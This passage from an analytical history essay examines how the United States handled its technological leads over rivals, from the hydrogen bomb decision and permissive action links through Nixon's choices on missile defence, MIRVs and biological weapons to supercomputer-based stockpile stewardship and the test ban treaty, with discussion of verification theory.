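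Several American generals favoured a preventive war against the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening one. Zaidi and Dafoe give practical reasons why it did not happen. The public was tired of war, and the Air Force had too few bombs and did not know where the Soviet atomic plants were. A strike would probably also have led to a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

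The Soviet Union copied what it could from the American project. Spies, including the British physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on information from inside the Manhattan Project. The United States also published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. Groves had supported publication, partly to define what scientists could safely discuss, and mistakenly thought the report would be of little use to the Soviets.

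### The hydrogen bomb decision

The Soviet test of August 1949 ended the monopoly, but the United States still had far more bombs. The immediate question in Washington was whether to build a hydrogen bomb, also called the "Super". An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse, and designers can make it more powerful by adding fuel.

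The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission in late October on whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. It thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out programme. They recommended making more and better atomic bombs instead.

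The members gave two sets of reasons. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, thought that the weapon could become a means of genocide and that refusing to build it would set an example. They also thought that America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply if the Soviets built one anyway. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed that the United States call the weapon wrong on ethical grounds and invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because existing methods would probably detect another country's test. The United States had just discovered the Soviet atomic test that way, from radioactive debris in the air.

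This addressed the problem of verification better than anything in the Baruch Plan. A hydrogen bomb was so difficult to build that no country was likely to rely on one without testing it, and a test of that size would be hard to hide. A country could still cheat by continuing research in secret, which might save it time, but it could not finish developing a bomb unnoticed.

Oppenheimer later had trouble explaining how far his opposition went. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, he agreed that the majority statement had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*. He added that he and his colleagues had told the commission that their opposition could not be permanent and unqualified.

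Most of the Atomic Energy Commission's five members sided with the scientists. The military and the leaders of the congressional atomic energy committee wanted the bomb, as did Edward Teller, the physicist who had promoted it for years. Truman asked Secretary of State Acheson, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and the commission's chairman, Lilienthal, for advice. Of the three, only Lilienthal had serious doubts. At a meeting of only a few minutes on 31 January 1950, Truman reportedly asked them whether the Russians could build the weapon. They said yes, and he approved the programme. He announced the decision that day, after almost no public debate.

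Truman never made Moscow the offer that Fermi and Rabi proposed, so nobody can say how Stalin would have responded. Soviet physicists had been working on a thermonuclear design since 1948, which weakens the claim that American restraint would have kept the weapon from being invented. But it does not show that Stalin would have refused a test ban, which would have limited both sides before either had a working thermonuclear bomb.

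### What the early computers were used for

When Truman gave his order, nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work. To find out, scientists had to calculate how heat, radiation and nuclear reactions would spread through the fuel in a fraction of a second. This took more arithmetic than people with desk calculators could easily do.

The United States also led in electronic computing. The Army had paid for ENIAC, one of the first general-purpose electronic computers, to calculate artillery tables, but its first large job, suggested by the mathematician John von Neumann, was a thermonuclear problem from Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the atomic bomb. Nicholas Metropolis and Stanley Frankel began running it in December 1945, six months before Baruch offered to put atomic energy under international control, and used about a million punched cards. This was an early use of a computing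 lead to race for a weapon, and it began before the Soviet Union had built even an atomic bomb.

The first calculation was too simplified to settle the matter, and Teller remained optimistic. In 1950 the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and Cornelius Everett calculated by hand that Teller's design needed far more tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, than he had expected. New calculations on ENIAC also cast doubt on the design. Early in 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different method, which uses radiation from an atomic bomb to compress a separate supply of fusion fuel. The laboratories then used newer computers to help design a test device.

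So computing helped the Americans abandon a bad design as well as develop a good one. The time this saved is hard to estimate. Soviet physicists, who relied heavily on teams of people with desk calculators, tested a smaller bomb with some fusion fuel in 1953. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Soviet equivalent of the American hydrogen bomb followed in November 1955, three years after the first American test.

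### The proposal to postpone the test

In 1952 Oppenheimer chaired a panel, which included Bush, that advised the State Department on disarmament. The panel suggested postponing the first full test of the new design, which the Atomic Energy Commission planned for November, so that the United States could propose that neither side test a hydrogen bomb. Like Fermi and Rabi's pledge, this early version of a nuclear test ban could rely on detecting explosions from outside the country. Bush also thought it wrong to confront the next president with a completed test, since the election was only days after the planned date.

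Senior officials rejected the idea in October. They doubted that Moscow would agree and did not want to lose time if the Soviet Union was working on the same weapon. The test, code-named Mike, took place on 1 November and produced an explosion of about 10 megatons, roughly 700 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Bush said in 1954 that the test had ruled out the only kind of agreement with the Soviets he had thought possible at the time.

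The United States could have delayed the Mike test by several months without falling behind the Soviet Union militarily. Mike was an experimental device the size of a building, with refrigerated fuel, and no aircraft could have dropped it. Two weeks after the test, the United States tested an ordinary atomic bomb of about 500 kilotons, which was more powerful than the bomb the Soviets tested the following August. It is much less certain that a delay would have led to a treaty, because relations were very bad and American soldiers were fighting a Soviet ally in Korea. But the chance of agreement did not have to be high to justify a delay that carried so little military risk.

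After the test, both countries built weapons they could deliver. As a result, according to Department of Energy figures, the number of American weapons rose a little over fourfold between 1952 and 1956, while their total explosive power rose about 184-fold, from 50 to 9,189 megatons. The superpowers agreed to limit their largest weapons only much later, when each could destroy the other.

### Locks on the weapons in Europe

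By the early 1960s the United States had placed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some for use by allied forces. Americans were supposed to keep control of the warheads until a war began. Members of a congressional committee who visited bases there in 1960 found that in practice this control could consist of a single American sentry beside an allied aircraft already carrying a nuclear bomb.

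The proposed solution was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a weapon from arming until someone enters the correct code. A higher American authority would hold the codes, so having the weapon would no longer be enough to use it. According to the National Security Archive, officials worried that an ally might seize a weapon or that a mentally disturbed person might try to fire one. President John F. Kennedy also wondered whether the arrangements with allies were legal. He stopped sending allies more weapons until plans for the locks were under way.

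On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) shows that he chose this plan from several prepared by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and that the locks required extra money from Congress. The order did not cover the long-range bombers and missiles based in the United States, which carried much of the country's nuclear firepower.

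This safety measure had real but modest drawbacks. The locks took money and engineering time, and commanders worried that a lock might fail or a code might arrive too late in a war. But the locks did not reduce the number or power of American weapons, and with more than 25,000 of them, the United States could easily accept these drawbacks. Kennedy could also order the change without a treaty, and American engineers could check the locks without asking anyone's permission.

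The American locks on nuclear weapons also made the Soviet Union safer, since it was the likely target of an unauthorised launch. Soviet locks would likewise make the United States safer. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the American devices in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly to let Moscow know about them. He explained the principle without revealing the design, and the Soviet Union later developed its own locks.

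Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, has studied when the United States did and did not share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. In Hatz's summary, Ding finds that the complexity of the technology and the level of trust both mattered. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but helping with a more complex system requires engineers from both sides to work together, and they may reveal how their own weapons work. Details of an advanced lock on a weapon could also help somebody bypass it.

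## Three American weapons leads under one president, 1969–1974

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, the Soviet Union was about to match the United States in long-range missiles. The remaining American advantages were mostly in technology, and Nixon handled three of them differently. He traded away most of a planned missile defence, pressed ahead with missiles that carry several warheads, and gave up biological weapons without asking for anything in return. The president, his main advisers and the rival were the same each time, so they cannot explain why the results differed.

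### Missile defence as a bargaining chip

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. The Soviet Union began building one around Moscow in the mid-1960s. President Lyndon Johnson proposed talks but made little progress, and he ordered a limited American system called Sentinel. In March 1969 Nixon replaced it with Safeguard. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes a plan for 12 sites, 19 radars and several hundred interceptors. Safeguard would mainly protect missile silos, bomber bases and command centres, starting with the Minuteman missile fields in North Dakota and Montana.

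Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought the United States could dominate missile defence. According to John D. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) (not the Maurer who wrote about the Washington Conference), they expected American electronics, precision manufacturing and digital computing to produce a far better system than the Soviets could build. Opponents thought a good defence would be dangerous because a country might be tempted to strike first if it expected to stop the weakened counterattack, and its rival would build more missiles to make sure enough got through.

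The Senate came within one vote of stopping Safeguard on 6 August 1969. Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54* records a 50–50 split on Senator Margaret Chase Smith's amendment to end all spending on Safeguard while allowing research on other ABM systems. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, as Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* pointed out, but Vice President Spiro Agnew also voted against it. An amendment to allow research on Safeguard but not deployment then failed by 49 votes to 51.

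The narrow result changed the Pentagon's position. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for 12 sites any time soon, so they wanted a treaty that would limit the Soviets to whatever Congress would allow the United States. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) already wanted tight limits on ABM systems, which they thought were destabilising. In April 1970, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States offered to limit each side to defending its capital. According to the National Security Archive, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, apparently expected a refusal. The Soviets quickly accepted, since they did not want an ABM race and could keep their Moscow system.

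The administration then tried to withdraw its own offer. In the summer of 1970, the Senate seemed readier to pay for defending missile fields, and in August it voted 52–47 against cutting $322.2 million for more Safeguard sites. The Pentagon began to insist on four American sites for every Soviet one. American negotiators spent much of 1971 pressing this demand and later reduced it to two for one. Laird and Packard wanted permission for thousands of short-range interceptors beside American silos while the Soviets kept only their Moscow site. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers.

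The ABM Treaty of 26 May 1972 allowed each country two sites with up to 100 launchers each, one around its capital and one around a missile field. It banned nationwide defences, as well as systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each side would check the other by "national technical means", chiefly satellites, and a joint commission would handle complaints. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to two, according to the U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty*. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site each, and Congress soon closed the American one.

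The United States gave up less than the plans for Safeguard suggest. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Kissinger's office acknowledged that the full system could not get through Congress "under any circumstances" and that even a four-site version had support mainly as a bargaining chip. Like Hughes in 1921, Nixon was trading away something Congress probably would not have funded. In return he got a limit on Soviet defences, which made it easier for American missiles to reach their targets, and an Interim Agreement that froze the number of missile launchers for five years, when the Soviet Union was building 200 to 300 new missiles a year.

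Safeguard had bargaining value because Soviet leaders had to consider what American industry could do if Congress changed its mind. They also had their own reasons to avoid an expensive race, so it is hard to say how much Safeguard contributed to the launcher freeze. But in 1970 Kissinger refused a separate ABM agreement because he wanted to keep some pressure on Moscow to limit its offensive missiles, and in the spring of 1971 the Soviets agreed to link the two.

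### Racing with multiple warheads

The freeze left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the United States with 1,054. American officials accepted the difference because the agreement counted launchers rather than warheads, and the United States was ahead in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs.

A MIRVed missile carries several warheads on a small powered platform called a bus. After the main rocket burns out, the bus changes direction and speed between releases, so each warhead falls towards a different target. Johnson had approved the American programme in January 1965, partly because many warheads could overwhelm the defences around Moscow.

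MIRVs also made striking first more attractive. If both sides have 1,000 missiles with one warhead each, an attacker must use at least one missile for every silo it destroys, so it gains no numerical advantage. With several warheads per missile, it can threaten all of the other side's silos with a small part of its force. In 1969 ACDA calculated that 400 large Soviet SS-9 missiles could carry 3,200 warheads, or about three for each of the 1,000 American Minuteman missiles. If each warhead had a 60 percent chance of destroying its target, a silo would have a 6.4 percent chance of surviving three of them (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and about 64 Minuteman missiles would be left. The same 400 missiles with single warheads would destroy about 240 silos and leave 760. If both sides had MIRVs, each government would have a reason in a crisis to fire its land-based missiles before it lost them. Submarines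 at sea would survive, so neither side could expect to escape retaliation.

The United States first tested MIRVs on 16 August 1968. Kieninger dates their deployment to 1971–72, but the first Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, entered service in June 1970. The Soviet Union began flight-testing its own MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. The United States therefore led by about five years in testing and four in deployment.

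A ban on MIRVs would have been easiest to check before the Americans finished their tests. Satellites and radar could detect a missile releasing several warheads in flight, but once a country had perfected the system, nobody could tell a MIRVed missile in its silo from an ordinary one without looking inside. By June 1969 the United States had tested MIRVed ICBMs only seven times and planned 21 more tests over the next year. Gerard Smith, the head of ACDA and chief SALT negotiator, proposed that both countries "stop where we are", with no MIRVs, no ABM systems and no more launchers. Nixon would not let him make this offer to the Soviets.

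On 9 April 1970, the Senate voted 72–6 for a nonbinding resolution, led by Edward Brooke of Massachusetts, urging Nixon to propose that both countries suspend deployment of offensive and defensive strategic weapons. That month the United States offered a MIRV ban at SALT, but on terms that suited it. The offer would have banned testing and deployment but allowed production, with inspectors on Soviet territory. The Americans had nearly finished testing, and the Soviets had not begun. Moscow replied with an offer that suited it just as well, a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and included no inspections.

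Kissinger's office later presented this exchange as a Soviet refusal. Kieninger argues that Nixon and Kissinger included inspections to make sure that Moscow would refuse. The advice they received supports this reading, since a presidential advisory committee under John McCloy and Kissinger's own scientific advisers thought that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors. It is less clear whether Moscow would have accepted a reasonable offer. An interviewee for WGBH, the Boston broadcaster, recalled senior Soviet officials saying that their government would have agreed to a test ban even though the Americans had already tested and the Soviets had not, but Kissinger did not believe this.

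Laird defended MIRVs in 1985 as a cheap way to respond to the Soviet build-up when Congress was hostile to military spending. They gave the United States more warheads that could survive a first strike, and a hedge against Soviet defences. In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the missiles SALT allowed the United States would carry about 5,900 warheads, compared with 3,700 for the Soviet Union.

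This advantage was real but temporary. The ABM Treaty had removed much of the need for a hedge against Soviet defences. Soviet missiles were also larger, so they could eventually carry more warheads than American ones. By March 1973 Kissinger was warning that without limits on Soviet MIRVs the United States would have "an unbelievable strategic problem". In May he asked the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept the ones it had. Brezhnev refused, and Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to put it forward. Nixon resigned in August 1974. That November his successor, Gerald Ford, and Brezhnev provisionally agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles each, which was too high to prevent a large build-up. The two countries added 12,000 warheads over the decade after SALT I, according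 to Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions*.

On 3 December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Michael Krepon disputes this account in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016). He argues that everyone involved knew what would follow and that Nixon and Kissinger judged the risk acceptable. The documents Kieninger cites favour Krepon's account, since in June 1969 Kissinger's staff had received ACDA's warning about the 3,200 Soviet warheads.

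William Hyland, one of Kissinger's aides, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and thought it had harmed American security. But he doubted that Nixon could have forced the Pentagon to accept both a MIRV ban and strict ABM limits, and persuaded Moscow too. The Pentagon would certainly have fought a ban. However, Nixon fought for Safeguard with less political support than he had for a MIRV ban, since 72 senators were asking for a freeze.

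### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons and would destroy its stocks. The military had worked on these weapons for 25 years but had only recently produced usable ones, according to *Biological warfare*, an Issues in Science and Technology review of Ed Regis's history of the programme. Nixon extended the ban to toxins (poisons made by living things) in February 1970. Over the next three years the United States destroyed its whole stockpile but continued research on defence. It also kept its chemical weapons, though it promised not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first.

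The reasons were mostly practical. An epidemic could spread unpredictably, perhaps to the attacker's own soldiers, and disease worked too slowly to be very useful in battle. The United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that germ weapons could become a cheap way to kill large numbers of people for countries that could not afford nuclear weapons, so a nuclear power had an interest in discouraging everyone from developing them. Nixon was also under pressure over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and over a 1968 incident in which nerve gas from an army test site in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep.

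Time's *Banning the Germs* reported that the Pentagon had insisted on matching Soviet capabilities, but Nixon rejected the argument. American intelligence knew little about the Soviet programme, so nobody could be sure whether the United States led, or by how much. This uncertainty mattered less than it would have for missiles, because the United States could deter the Soviet Union without having more biological weapons.

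Britain had already proposed a treaty that dealt with biological weapons separately from chemical weapons, which were a harder problem. The Soviet Union came round to the idea in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but doesn't provide for inspections. A government that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

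The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially did civilian work and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox, and tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant bacteria. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States that year, recalled that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons.

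Soviet cheating does not show that Nixon made a mistake, because his decision did not depend on Soviet compliance and the United States could still answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. But the hope that American restraint would persuade the Soviet Union to stop proved wrong, and the convention gave other governments no good way to detect the cheating.

### The three leads compared

| | Missile defence | MIRVs | Biological weapons |
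|---|---|---|---|
| How large and lasting was the lead? | Better technology, mostly not yet built | Five years in testing, four in deployment | Usable weapons, but Soviet progress unknown |
| Who could decide? | Nixon, with Congress controlling the money | Nixon, despite a non-binding Senate vote | Nixon, after a review by the agencies |
| Who gained or lost by restraint? | Taxpayers gained, and Pentagon supporters of ABM lost | The Pentagon would have lost a cheap way to add warheads | A small programme closed, and most of the military lost little |
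| Could others check? | Yes, from satellites | Yes, until testing was complete | No |
| What did the rival do next? | Kept its Moscow system | Deployed its own MIRVs in 1974 | Signed the ban and secretly expanded |

What the administration thought it would lose explains the American choices better than whether a limit could be checked. It expected little military benefit from biological weapons and doubted that Congress would pay for a large ABM system, while MIRVs were cheap, useful and already close to deployment. Ease of monitoring does not explain the choices, because Nixon gave up biological weapons, which were the hardest to monitor, and went ahead with MIRVs when the United States could have monitored a timely test ban. Congress influenced the choices in a similar way. It could block Safeguard by refusing money, but on MIRVs the Senate only offered advice, which Nixon could ignore.

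Whether compliance could be verified had more to do with how the Soviet Union behaved afterwards. It violated the convention on a huge scale, and nobody could verify compliance with it. It also broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, but American satellites found the radar in 1983. The Soviet government later admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar.

### Why inspection can put the inspected at risk

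If an arms race is expensive for both sides, both should prefer an agreement with enough inspection to prevent cheating. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why they often fail to get one. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn how to attack it. The paper's clearest example is Iraq in the 1990s. The office that hid Saddam Hussein's weapons programmes also handled his personal security, and the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. Inspecting that office properly would have put him in danger even if he had no weapons left to hide.

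Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that watches it. In each period, a secret effort costs *k* and has a probability λ of producing the new weapon. The watching state detects the effort with probability τ. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished, *S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding a conflict or arms race, and δ, a number just below 1, discounts the future. An agreement can deter cheating when

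δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose when the agreement collapses, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With λ = 0.05, *k* = 0.1, *S* = 4 and, for simplicity, δ = 1, the watching state has to detect cheating at least 18 percent of the time if *G* is 20 and at least 71 percent if *G* is 60. Monitoring therefore has to be closer when a secret weapon would change the balance more.

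This sets a minimum level of monitoring, and the danger of exposing military secrets sets a maximum. Above that maximum, the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement can work. Governments can avoid the problem when satellites or spies reveal enough without the other side's help.

Better technology can also bring the minimum below the maximum. In the 1980s, the United States wanted to ban Soviet SS-20 missiles, which were made in the same factory as the permitted SS-25. Opening every missile container would have revealed too much about the SS-25, so American engineers developed a scanner for the factory gate that could tell the two apart without revealing the rest of the design. The scanner helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible, as did political change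 in Moscow, where the new leaders decided that inspections would embarrass their generals more than endanger the country. Vaynman's 2026 book argues that the uncertainty created by domestic change can make rivals more willing to reach agreements.

The theory explains the ABM Treaty well. Launchers and large radars were visible from space, so neither side had to admit inspectors. It also explains why a MIRV ban became so difficult after 1970, when checking would have meant looking inside the missiles. But it does not explain why there was no ban in 1969. Coe and Vaynman predict a deal whenever a government can monitor the other side well enough from outside, and American experts thought the United States could. Laird did object that the United States might miss secret improvements to Soviet missile defences, which would have made a MIRV ban riskier, but Nixon and Kissinger mainly wanted to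 keep the weapon. Coe and Vaynman reply to this kind of objection that even a government seeking superiority should want it at the lowest cost, but Nixon saw MIRVs as the low-cost way to get it.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder case for their theory, which predicts that governments will not agree to a ban they cannot monitor. The United States could accept such a ban because it had already decided to give up the weapons and had nuclear weapons to fall back on. The Soviet Union valued biological weapons more and cheated, as the theory would predict. The danger of inspection became an issue later. In 1991, after the Soviet programme had been exposed, the United States opposed stronger monitoring of the convention, mainly to protect its own research on biological defence.

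### Arms control as a form of competition

John D. Maurer explains why a country that is ahead might want a treaty even if it doesn't want to stop competing. He distinguishes three aims that people have for arms control: disarmament, making war less likely by limiting the most dangerous kinds of weapon, and gaining an advantage. A government seeking advantage uses a treaty to restrict the weapons its rival is good at, or to delay competition until conditions suit it better. It sees the agreement as temporary.

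The ABM Treaty served more than one of these aims. Smith and the State Department wanted to limit a weapon they thought dangerous. Laird and Packard wanted to stop the Soviets from building defences while Congress was holding the Americans back, and they hoped to build a better system later. They preferred to let both sides keep testing, although a complete ban would have been easier to verify because any ABM test would have been a violation. They also preserved research on more advanced systems, and Pentagon and White House officials insisted on a clause that let either country withdraw. President George W. Bush gave notice under that clause in December 2001.

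SALT I as a whole also fits this account. Kissinger's office told supporters that the agreements interrupted Soviet programmes without affecting MIRVs or the new submarines the United States was planning. The agreements shifted the competition from the number of missiles, where the Soviets were gaining, to technology, where the Americans were ahead. Smith had warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels", and Nixon and Kissinger were counting on that. But they misjudged how long the American advantage would last. The limits on launchers ran for five years, and the Soviet Union had MIRVs within about two years.

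Biological weapons fit Maurer's idea less well. Meselson's argument was partly about advantage, since a world without cheap weapons of mass killing suited a country that had expensive ones. But Nixon renounced the weapons before there was a treaty, which left the Soviet Union free to keep building them. The decision failed to restrict the main rival and worked better as a way to drop a weapon the United States did not need.

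## Supercomputers, nuclear testing and export controls, 1992–2016

In the 1990s, a lead in computing helped the United States give up nuclear test explosions. It paid its weapons laboratories to build the world's fastest computers so that they could check the arsenal by simulation. In 2015, it used its lead in computer chips to hold China back by refusing to let Intel supply several Chinese supercomputers. These are the closest precedents for AI because the lead was in computing power itself.

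### How the United States stopped testing

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, all of them underground after 1963. In 1992 Congress used a spending bill to impose a nine-month moratorium on testing. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 2 October, although he disliked the moratorium. *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999), a report by Congress's own auditors at GAO, attributes the moratorium to Congress and dates it to September. That account is more accurate than the one in *Delivering Insight* (Larzelere, 2009), a history that the Livermore weapons laboratory commissioned, which credits Bush with halting the tests.

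President Bill Clinton extended the moratorium in 1993 and wanted a permanent treaty. His advisers disagreed about whether it should allow very small tests. According to The Independent, the Pentagon asked for it to allow explosions equivalent to up to 500 tonnes of TNT, about a thirtieth as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Clinton refused. On 11 August 1995, in his *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, he backed a "zero yield" treaty, which would ban nuclear explosions of any size. He signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in September 1996.

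American law was less strict than the treaty, because the statute that replaced the moratorium in 1996 would lapse if any foreign state tested a weapon. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and the United States has chosen not to test since then.

### What the simulations had to do

The United States had also stopped designing new warheads, so it had to keep the old ones longer than their designers had planned. A Los Alamos official called them "the Ferraris of the nuclear-weapons age", meaning that they were small and hard to manufacture, and that some had little margin for error. Nobody knew much about how decades of radiation would affect their parts, and factories could no longer make exact copies of many of those parts.

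The Energy Department responded with science-based stockpile stewardship. Scientists would inspect ageing warheads, run experiments that stopped short of a self-sustaining chain reaction, and use the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) to simulate complete explosions.

A simulation of this kind divides the warhead into many small cells and calculates how heat, pressure and nuclear reactions change each one over a series of tiny time steps. Older programs mostly worked in one or two dimensions, which was usually enough because the main parts of a new warhead were highly symmetrical and scientists could settle any doubts with a test. But damage from ageing may affect only one side of a part, so the new programs had to work in three dimensions. Scientists checked each program by comparing its results with measurements from past tests.

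Livermore estimated that it needed more than 100 teraFLOP/s, or 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. Its best computer at the time performed 13.7 billion, so it needed a 7,000-fold increase in ten years. GAO gives some of the reasoning. Certain two-dimensional calculations had taken up to 500 hours on an older Cray supercomputer, and the same calculation in three dimensions is 1,000 times larger. The new machines would be about 10,000 times faster than those used to design the weapons. At that speed, the three-dimensional version would take 500 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 50 hours, which was within the several days the department was willing to wait.

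But a fuller treatment of the physics could make the calculation another 100,000 times larger, and the same machine would need more than 500 years to finish it. By these figures, 100 teraFLOP/s was enough to run the calculation in three dimensions, but with only a small part of the fuller physics.

The ten-year deadline came mostly from the age of the staff. The department wanted scientists who had worked on real tests to judge the simulations, and most of those scientists would soon retire. Victor Reis, who ran the department's weapons programmes, told a workshop in 1994 that if the simulations were not ready in time, the United States would need to resume testing, which would probably not be possible.

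### The machines and their cost

Nobody sold computers this fast, and the supercomputer industry was shrinking as its main customer, the federal government, cut spending. ASCI paid companies to link thousands of microprocessors of the kind the personal computer market had made cheap. Many experts doubted that anyone could program such machines effectively, or that machines with so many parts would run for long without breaking down.

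| Machine | Laboratory | Builder | Year | Speed (teraFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCI Red | Sandia | Intel | 1996 | just over 1 |
| Blue Mountain | Los Alamos | SGI-Cray | 1998 | over 1 |
| Blue Pacific | Livermore | IBM | 1998 | over 1 |
| White | Livermore | IBM | 2000 | about 10 |
| Purple | Livermore | IBM | 2005 | 100 |
| BlueGene/L | Livermore | IBM | 2005 | 360 at peak |

Purple had more than 12,000 processors and BlueGene/L more than 131,000. The programme cost over $5.2 billion in its first decade, and more than 80 percent of that supported people rather than equipment. In 1995 the department expected to spend $1.7 billion by fiscal year 2001, but by 1999 it had raised that estimate to $2.9 billion.

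Larzelere, who helped to lead ASCI in its early days, concludes that it met all its major goals. But in 1999 the auditors found the planning so poor that they could not tell which of the programme's hundreds of milestones had been met. ASCI reached its speed target about a year after the date given to the auditors. It is much harder to check whether the simulations are right about a 40-year-old warhead, because the only conclusive test would be to explode one.

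### How the laboratories came to accept the ban

The laboratories had the most to lose from a test ban. Testing was their main way of learning whether a weapon worked, and they were already facing large budget cuts after the Cold War. Presidents also found it hard to overrule them, because the laboratory directors had to tell the president each year whether the weapons were safe and reliable. A president who banned tests against their advice would have had trouble defending the decision in Congress.

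Reis's solution was to compensate them for what they lost. He had orders to shrink the weapons complex, but he thought its strength lay in the laboratories. He later said he first had to "save the Laboratories", and that the treaty gave him the reason to do it. Large experiments and computers would keep their scientists busy with difficult work after testing ended.

The laboratory directors had to be persuaded. Sandia's director told Congress in 1996 that scientists still did not understand some aspects of nuclear explosive design at the level of physical principles. The director of Los Alamos said that the necessary calculations would take 100 years on existing machines. Bruce Tarter, Livermore's director, recalled being "very skeptical". ASCI's managers tried to win over the weapons scientists by putting experienced weapons staff on the executive committee and holding regular meetings where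 researchers from all three laboratories could criticise the work.

Clinton also attached conditions to the treaty, which officials called safeguards. International Information Programs' *Fact Sheet*, from a government information service, lists them, and each one answered a particular worry:

- The stewardship programme and a commitment to maintain the laboratories protected the scientists' work.
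- Test readiness meant that the country could start testing again if it had to.
- Better intelligence and monitoring would help to catch cheats.
- The president could withdraw from the treaty and test if a problem with the weapons threatened the country's supreme national interests.

Clinton (1995) said he was able to choose zero yield because the energy secretary and the laboratory directors assured him that they could maintain the deterrent without tests. Congress had already stopped the testing in 1992, before Reis took office, but compensating the laboratories helped to turn a temporary halt into a permanent policy that they were willing to defend.

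By 1999 the whole stewardship programme cost about $4.5 billion a year. The laboratory directors had a conflict of interest, because they judged whether simulation could replace testing and also ran the laboratories that received the money. They might lose research funding if they sounded too confident, but expressing too much doubt might bring back testing.

### The Senate vote and the treaty in 2026

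The directors' support had limits. At Senate hearings in October 1999, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson was confident about stewardship, but according to the Arms Control Association the three directors warned that the country was entering "uncharted waters". James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defense and energy, argued that confidence in the weapons would inevitably decline. *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him as saying that stewardship might begin to halt the decline around 2010, but that nobody could tell how far confidence would have fallen by then.

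Opponents also thought other countries could cheat. Clinton had admitted in 1995 that American monitoring could not detect very small tests with high confidence. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority, but the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Although they opposed a permanent ban, most opponents still wanted the moratorium on testing to continue, according to International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999).

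The treaty has still not taken effect. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 188 countries had signed it and 179 had ratified it by September 2026, but it requires ratification by all of 44 specified countries. Of these, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. An international organisation already runs a worldwide monitoring network, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

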